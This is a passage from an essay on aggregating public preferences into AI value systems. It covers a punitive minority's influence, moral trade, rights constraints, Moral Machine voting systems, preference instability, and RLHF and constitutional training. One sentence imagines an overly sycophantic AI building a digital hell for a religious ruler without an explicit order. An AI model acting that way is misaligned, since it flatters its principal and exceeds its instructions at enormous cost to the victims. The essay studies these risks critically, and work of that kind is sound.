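Cole could lose his standing because he is a foreigner, or because of a rule meant to protect people like him. Baum considers excluding antisocial people and compares this to democracies that don't let convicted criminals vote. Such a rule might be meant to keep sadists out of the total, but a conviction is much easier to identify than a sadistic wish, so the rule could easily exclude Cole and keep the 12.

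People who haven't been born yet can't answer a survey, so somebody has to speak for them, and the result may depend heavily on who does. Digital minds, if they are possible, would create a further problem because people could copy them. If they had votes, the minority of 12 could outvote the other 88 by making 77 copies of an AI that agrees with them, which would give them 89 votes. Yet Baum thinks it is arguably unjust to deny AIs a vote simply because they would win, and he compares doing so to white rule in South Africa under apartheid.

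One way to reduce the conflict is to separate protection from voting. Children can't vote in national elections, but the law still forbids torturing them. A designer could count harm to digital minds without giving every copy a vote, though in a weighted sum each additional copy's gains and losses would still count.

People would also have reason to fight for control over who counts. A later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024), describes how people could bias an AI by changing the values of the society it learns from. According to a summary of the paper, Baum warns that they could even change who belongs to that society, through policies on childbirth or through genocide. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues more generally that combining people's views only moves the moral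 choices somewhere else, often out of sight. The choice to leave out Cole's loss, for example, would not be visible in the final total.

### Dividing resources

The community could divide its resources equally and let each person's AI serve that person, instead of making one decision for everyone. The 12 would then control 12 percent of the resources without needing to win a vote, compensate anyone or change anyone's mind.

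Division works well when people mostly want different things for themselves. Forethought describes one group making the Milky Way into a utopia by ordinary standards while a group of utilitarians takes all the other reachable galaxies. Both get nearly everything they want. But the 87 object to Cole's suffering wherever it happens, so giving the 12 their own territory doesn't settle the disagreement. Cole could use his own 1 percent to defend himself, and the others might help him. But the 12 could still create new victims, who would have no share to defend themselves with.

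They would also need far less than 12 percent. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics who controlled even 1 percent of the accessible universe could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

### Could AI make endless punishment possible?

Today punishment costs money, and every prisoner eventually dies. Althaus and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could remove both limits. If minds can run on computers and suffer there, tormenting one might cost little more than the electricity, and it would never have to die. Opposition would also weaken, because taxpayers would no longer have a financial reason to object.

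AI could also help rulers stay in power. It could supply the surveillance and propaganda to crush a revolt. Life extension or a digital copy of a dictator's brain could let him rule indefinitely. Stronger defensive technology might keep other countries from intervening. North Korea already deters intervention with nuclear weapons, although its economy is worth only about $30 billion a year. More speculatively, an overly sycophantic AI serving a religious ruler might build a hell without an explicit order, to make his scripture come true.

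One weak point in the scenario is the gap between survey answers and action, as with Sapolsky's fantasy about Hitler. Baum describes an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. An AI that watched her drive would judge her values differently from one that gave her a questionnaire. Similarly, most people who favour hell in a survey have never tried to torture anyone. That is a reason to doubt that 12 percent would go through with it, though it isn't conclusive, since the law and the cost would stop most of them anyway.

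Religious belief is as likely to restrain people from building a hell as to encourage them. Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has called for humans to build one, and they expect most believers to consider the idea blasphemous. The number of supporters may matter less than who they are, because 12 percent of the public couldn't build a hell without control of powerful AI, and a dictator who had that control wouldn't need public support.

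Finally, outsiders could intervene. Foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, but only after both regimes had killed enormous numbers of people. Althaus and his co-authors reply that outsiders may consider intervention too great a sacrifice, believe they have no right to interfere, or not care about victims who are far away or digital. The scenario depends on several uncertain conditions, including digital minds that can suffer and a ruler who wants them to, so it is much less likely than the survey figures alone might suggest. But each step that AI makes easier removes an obstacle that has protected people so far.

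### Moral trade and threats

Suppose the 12 have their share of the resources and are about to use it on Cole. The 87 could pay them not to. Ord calls this kind of exchange *moral trade*, meaning trade that is possible because people's moral views differ. In his main example, Victoria worries most about animals and Paul about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to the poor, and both think the world is better for it.

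The 12 will accept no less than 12g, and the 87 will pay at most 87d. If Cole has nothing to contribute, trade saves him only when 87d exceeds 12g, however large L is. People who care a little may not care enough to pay. Forethought is more hopeful about suffering that nobody wants. If most people neglect digital minds only because they don't think about them, a concerned minority could buy better treatment for those minds at a low price.

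If the 12 only enjoy the sight of suffering, a convincing film would be a less harmful deal, but a retributivist would refuse it, as in the island case. Fanatics might refuse any offer. Althaus and his co-authors cite evidence that offering people something in return for compromising a sacred value can backfire, because they see the offer as an insult or a betrayal.

Even a successful deal is dangerous, because once the 12 have received money for sparing Cole, other people have a reason to claim that they want someone to suffer, or to start wanting it. The online essay *Counterfactual Trust* illustrates this danger with a neighbour who plans a house extension that would block your view of the ocean. You could pay him not to build it, but you can't easily tell whether he really wants the extension or announced it only to get your money.

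Some will also make threats openly. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat a large number of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, Bob may think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Kind people are the easiest to extort and perhaps the least willing to make threats. Althaus and his co-authors add that people tend to believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises, which makes it hard to reach a peace deal with him. Advanced AI could help by enforcing contracts, but it might also make threats more believable.

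Never paying in response to threats would remove the incentive to make them, but Cole would suffer whenever someone carried out a threat anyway. Trade is also undemocratic in that a rich objector can do far more for Cole than a poor one, and future people can't make an offer at all.

### Rights that no vote can override

A right against endless punishment would protect Cole even if the 12 cared a great deal and the 87 cared very little. Wojtowicz and colleagues formalize this idea mathematically, showing how to train an AI to maximize total welfare while keeping the harm to any one person or group below a set limit. In Cole's case, a limit of 100 units would rule out a loss of 10,000, however much the supporters stood to gain.

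But they measure a person's welfare as an average across all the decisions the AI makes. An average loss limit of 100 units would still allow a 1 percent chance of losing 10,000. A designer who wants to rule out endless punishment therefore has to forbid the act itself. The limit also protects only the people in the model, so a right against endless punishment has to cover outsiders, future people and any digital minds that can suffer. If the 12 have their own territory, somebody has to be allowed to inspect it, which reduces the independence that division was supposed to give them.

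Taking a decision away from voters also makes the process less democratic. Forethought worries about the opposite danger, that a majority will ban harmless things a minority values highly, and a long list of entrenched rights could have the same effect. If 60 of the 100 sincerely believed that Cole deserved to suffer forever, the right would still prevent it, and the people who wrote the list would have had more influence than anyone else.

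A narrow right keeps this drawback small. Althaus and his colleagues point out that a system can include everyone in its decisions and still limit which outcomes it allows. If the only limit were a ban on endless suffering, the 12 could still vote on everything else, including taxes, prisons and the length of Cole's sentence. Excluding them from the total would take away their vote on all of those questions, and it wouldn't protect Cole if a majority later came to share their view.

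## Evidence from AI systems built on public preferences

Cole's community is invented, but researchers have built systems that act on the combined preferences of many real people. The best-known data for such systems come from a website about self-driving cars, whose visitors gave criminals a very low priority.

### Criminals in the Moral Machine

Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and somebody would die either way. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports about 40 million of these decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

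The scenarios tested nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Visitors most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also moderately preferred sparing people who crossed legally over jaywalkers.

Awad and colleagues included criminals, along with characters such as doctors and pregnant women, mostly to make the scenarios less repetitive, and criminality was not one of the nine factors. They also calculated how often visitors spared each character compared with an ordinary adult. Babies ranked first, while criminals ranked below dogs and just above cats, the only humans to rank below an animal. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* quotes the transport researcher Noah Goodall, who called it unethical to put dogs before criminals.

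A low rank does not necessarily reflect a wish to punish. Old men and old women ranked just above dogs, and hardly anyone thinks that old people deserve to die. Visitors may have sacrificed criminals because they expected the criminals to hurt somebody later or thought criminals contribute less to society. The word "criminal" could also mean a shoplifter or a murderer.

The jaywalkers are somewhat better evidence, because visitors could see what the jaywalkers had done wrong. But death is far out of proportion to jaywalking, so standard retributivism can't justify the preference. Some visitors may have thought that people who ignore a red light accept the risk of an accident, and that shifting that risk onto someone who waited would be unfair.

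The preference against jaywalkers was stronger in richer countries and in those with a stronger rule of law. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in other countries are used to seeing others break rules without much punishment. But in the experiments by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, people punished generous players more where the rule of law was weak. Harshness towards rule-breakers may therefore have quite different causes from harshness towards people who have done nothing wrong. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares answers on a website with behaviour in a money game.

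### When people can choose equality

The Moral Machine website did not let people choose to treat two lives as equally valuable. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this made people look more discriminatory than they are. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how companies should program self-driving cars. Among those who had to choose between two groups, 87.7 percent would save women over men. Among those who could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9 percent did so.

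In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to ignore a given feature when deciding whom to kill. Large majorities still chose this option for gender (93 percent), fitness (89 percent) and social status (85 percent). The exception was lawfulness, where 53 percent wanted the car to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers.

In a published reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first study's equal option left out the word "kill", which made it sound nicer than the alternatives. They also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who finished the scenarios and then used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The midpoint meant that the factor should make no difference. It was the most common choice for gender, fitness and social status, but not for lawfulness.

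The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which could have influenced the results. But two methods suggest that many people want a car to favour the law-abiding even when they can easily say otherwise. Neither method asked about criminals as such, so we don't know whether criminals would still rank below dogs if visitors could choose equality.

The slider results also complicate the earlier conjecture that people who write general rules for an AI will be harsher than people who judge particular cases. In the scenarios, visitors tended to save executives over homeless people, but on the sliders they most often said that status shouldn't matter, so their general rule was kinder than their particular judgments. Perhaps people state a principle of equality when they notice that a principle is at stake, which was easy to miss in scenarios that varied many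 things at once.

### A voting system for cars

The Moral Machine was meant to describe people's views, but some of the same researchers then used its data to automate decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors, about 14 each, to build a system that could choose between accidents in a fraction of a second.

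The researchers first estimated how much weight each visitor gave to 23 features. These included whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and the number of each of the site's 20 character types. One type was criminals, so the system learned a value for a criminal's life. The researchers then averaged the weights of all 1.3 million visitors. In an emergency, the system uses these averages to score each possible outcome and picks the highest.

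Averaging weights is different from counting votes. Suppose the car must kill either a criminal or an ordinary man. For each of 100 voters, the system has estimated the criminal's score minus the other man's:

| Voters | Criminal's score minus the other man's | How often such a voter would spare the criminal |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | +0.1 | 54% |
| 12 | −1 | 16% |

The average is (88 × 0.1 − 12 × 1) / 100 = −0.032, so the car kills the criminal. If each voter instead backed the man they would usually spare, the criminal would win by 88 to 12. The 12 prevail because they choose more consistently, which the model treats like a stronger preference. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or badly informed visitors to cancel out, and it may well, but a group that always answers the same way then has more influence over the result.

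The researchers tested how closely the averaged weights matched a Borda count of the visitors' estimated preferences. With two possible outcomes, the two methods agreed 98.2 percent of the time. That is good for a shortcut, but it measures only how accurately the system reproduces the visitors' preferences. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using such data as a moral benchmark because they show only what people choose on average, not whether that choice is right.

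Noothigattu and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and accept that its list of features is open to dispute. They would use it only when the law doesn't settle what the car should do. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed prohibiting any distinction based on personal features such as age. If a country made that rule binding and applied it to criminal records, the weight on criminals would never affect a decision. A simpler remedy, which Bigman and Gray mention for features such as gender and age, is to build cars that can't detect the feature.

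Researchers still use data from the Moral Machine. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) tests a method of collective choice on preferences estimated from that data, treating each of 137 countries as one voter. This gives a country of a few hundred thousand people as much influence as India. If people in some countries are more punitive than in others, a designer could make the result harsher or milder by switching from counting people to counting countries.

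### Answers that change within days

Training a system on answers from a single session assumes that people would give the same answers next week. Researchers have tested this assumption with another life-and-death choice, asking participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about which patient should get a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Individuals gave the same answer about 99 percent of the time when almost everyone agreed on the choice, but departed from their usual answer in roughly 10 to 18 percent of cases when people disagreed with one another. The two studies were small, with 19 and 52 participants.

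Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average they changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice involved several trade-offs. Consecutive sessions were about two days apart, so few participants can have rethought their moral views in between.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the larger of the two earlier studies, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests they were unsure. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear pattern. A designer who always trusts the latest answer, assuming it reflects more thought, may therefore sometimes be relying on someone who has got tired and started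 to simplify.

These studies measured how stable each person's answers were, and individual changes could partly cancel out in a large group. They also suggest that firm views are more stable than judgments about close cases. Someone who would never give a kidney to a murderer if another patient needed it would probably answer the same way every time. In a system that averages weights, as in the example of the 12 voters, that consistency gives them extra influence.

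Keswani and colleagues described each patient by eight features, including the number of past violent crimes. They selected the features partly because people consider them morally relevant. Once criminal record is included, the model will learn a weight for it, and a hospital that used the model could refuse a kidney to a man who served his sentence twenty years ago. A retributivist who believes punishment should be proportionate to the crime should object, since the patient would be punished twice for the same crime. Some participants may not have wanted to punish such a patient, and may have thought that a criminal record was a reasonable way to break a tie when only one kidney was available.

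### What 1,500 people want from a chatbot

Language models handle far more varied requests than a car or a kidney programme, so developers can't list the relevant features in advance. They can instead ask people an open question about what they want. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed short descriptions by 1,500 people in 75 countries of how an AI language model should always behave. The descriptions come from PRISM, a public dataset that also includes the same people's ratings of chatbot responses.

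| What people asked for | Share |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Friendliness and care | 23% |
| Usefulness | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Keeping people safe from harm | 21% |
| Fairness and no discrimination | 12% |
| Guardrails on what the AI will say or do | 7% |

The most common objection, from 18 percent, was to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. About 3 percent objected to guardrails, often because they saw them as censorship. One person wanted the AI to allow "supposed 'hate speech'", a request that could reflect hostility to some group or just a belief in free speech.

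None of the respondents asked for forgiveness, but that doesn't necessarily mean they oppose it. None asked for self-respect or meaning in life either, and few people are against those. Respondents each wrote about 40 words on whatever came to mind, and most had probably never thought of a chatbot as something that could forgive.

The lack of punitive requests in the results is just as hard to interpret. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the answers using an adapted list of human values that has no category for punishment, revenge or cruelty. A request for an AI that condemns criminals would have gone under another heading or none. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers also agreed only moderately.

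The question was also about how a chatbot should behave, and people can want different things from a chatbot than from a court. A man who thinks murderers should suffer forever may still want a chatbot to give him polite, accurate help with his tax return and not lecture him, so his answer would look benign. These results are reasonable evidence that people rarely think of punishment when they imagine an assistant, but they don't show what the same people would want from an AI that ran prisons.

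The 1,500 participants also do not represent the world. All were English-speaking crowdworkers, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge poor coverage of the Global South. Responses could be quite different in Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, where the six-country survey found high agreement with creating hell.

### Do ratings express real preferences?

RLHF trains models on people's reactions to particular answers, and those reactions may be a poor guide to what those people want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found two in which a user had chosen the response with the most factual errors, even though truthfulness was the most popular request overall.

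Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't express a preference. People often answer survey questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The researchers looked for signs of both in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be.

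In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, someone rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, and a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. About one in six pairs of ratings for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave an identical exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. They concluded that 25 reflected no opinion, 14 an opinion formed on the spot, and four a mistake or confusion about the task. They classified only one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In that case, the AI had agreed that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person, and the rater gave its response 63 on one occasion and 85 on another. This single case fits the idea that people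 have real views about wrongdoers but are less sure how far an AI should endorse those views.

The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these cases do not show that most ratings are meaningless. The results on harm are more worrying. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests.

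Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a bias towards permissiveness, but it could also come from random answers. If most of the requests are clearly harmful, someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50 and look permissive without holding any view. The researchers respond to a similar objection by noting that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. But as in the six-country survey, passing these checks doesn't rule out carelessness.

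Either explanation would matter for cruelty, because models learn from harm ratings which requests to refuse, including requests for help in tormenting somebody. If noisy ratings make such requests look less harmful, the model could become more willing to help, even if none of the raters wanted anyone to suffer. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't shown that this happens in a finished model, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve one. Still, because it could happen, a cruel answer from a chatbot is not by itself evidence that its raters were cruel.

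### Raters' beliefs and developers' instructions

Raters may not be expressing their own views, even if they are careful and their views are settled. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. The company asked raters to consider whether each answer was helpful, honest and harmless, then reduced their judgements to a single score. That score therefore combined the raters' own views with the company's criteria.

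A rater's choice between two drafts can teach a model the opposite of what she believes about a case. Suppose a user asks whether a dying murderer should go free. A rater who firmly believes he should die in prison may still choose the draft that recommends mercy, because the other draft gloats about his death and she was instructed to avoid harmful answers. A rater who favours mercy may choose the draft that recommends prison, because it describes the law more accurately and she was instructed to reward honesty.

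A chatbot's refusal to endorse cruelty is weak evidence that its raters are kind, because they may only have been following clear instructions from the developer. We also can't use the survey figures on hell or the death penalty to predict how a chatbot will answer, because developers' instructions could suppress a punitive attitude that most raters share or introduce one that few hold.

A developer could measure the effect of its instructions to raters fairly cheaply. It could give the same raters the same pairs of drafts about punishment twice, a few weeks apart, once with the usual instructions and once with a request for their own opinion. A third round, with the usual instructions again, would show how much their answers change even when the instructions are the same. If the answers changed more than that between the first two rounds, the difference in instructions would probably be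 the reason.

Developers have even more control when they train a model on a constitution. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that Anthropic's earlier principles drew on sources such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which forbids torture and cruel punishment. A model, rather than human raters, then judged answers by those principles. One principle was to prefer the answer least likely to offend a non-Western audience. The public's attitudes enter such a process mainly through the model's estimate of what other people think, which could make its answers more or less favourable to harsh punishment. A model that wrongly estimated that most people in some region support flogging might avoid criticising it.

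Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project led by Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth with colleagues at Anthropic, drew up a constitution from public input. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale complain that it included only US citizens, a restriction that matters for principles about punishment. Judging by Pew's online survey and the six-country survey, a simple majority of Americans might well vote for a principle supporting the death penalty, but almost certainly not for one in favour of creating hell. A rule requiring broad agreement across political groups would probably exclude the death penalty principle too, because Republicans and Democrats disagree strongly about executions.

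The organisers of such a project also decide which proposals the public can vote on. A moderator who deletes a call for torture before the vote applies one of Goodin's input filters, and the finished constitution will look the same whether one person or a hundred proposed it. Organisers could publish every deleted proposal with the reason for its deletion. Researchers could then count the punitive ones, and retributivists could check whether moderators had treated arguments for proportionate punishment as calls for cruelty.
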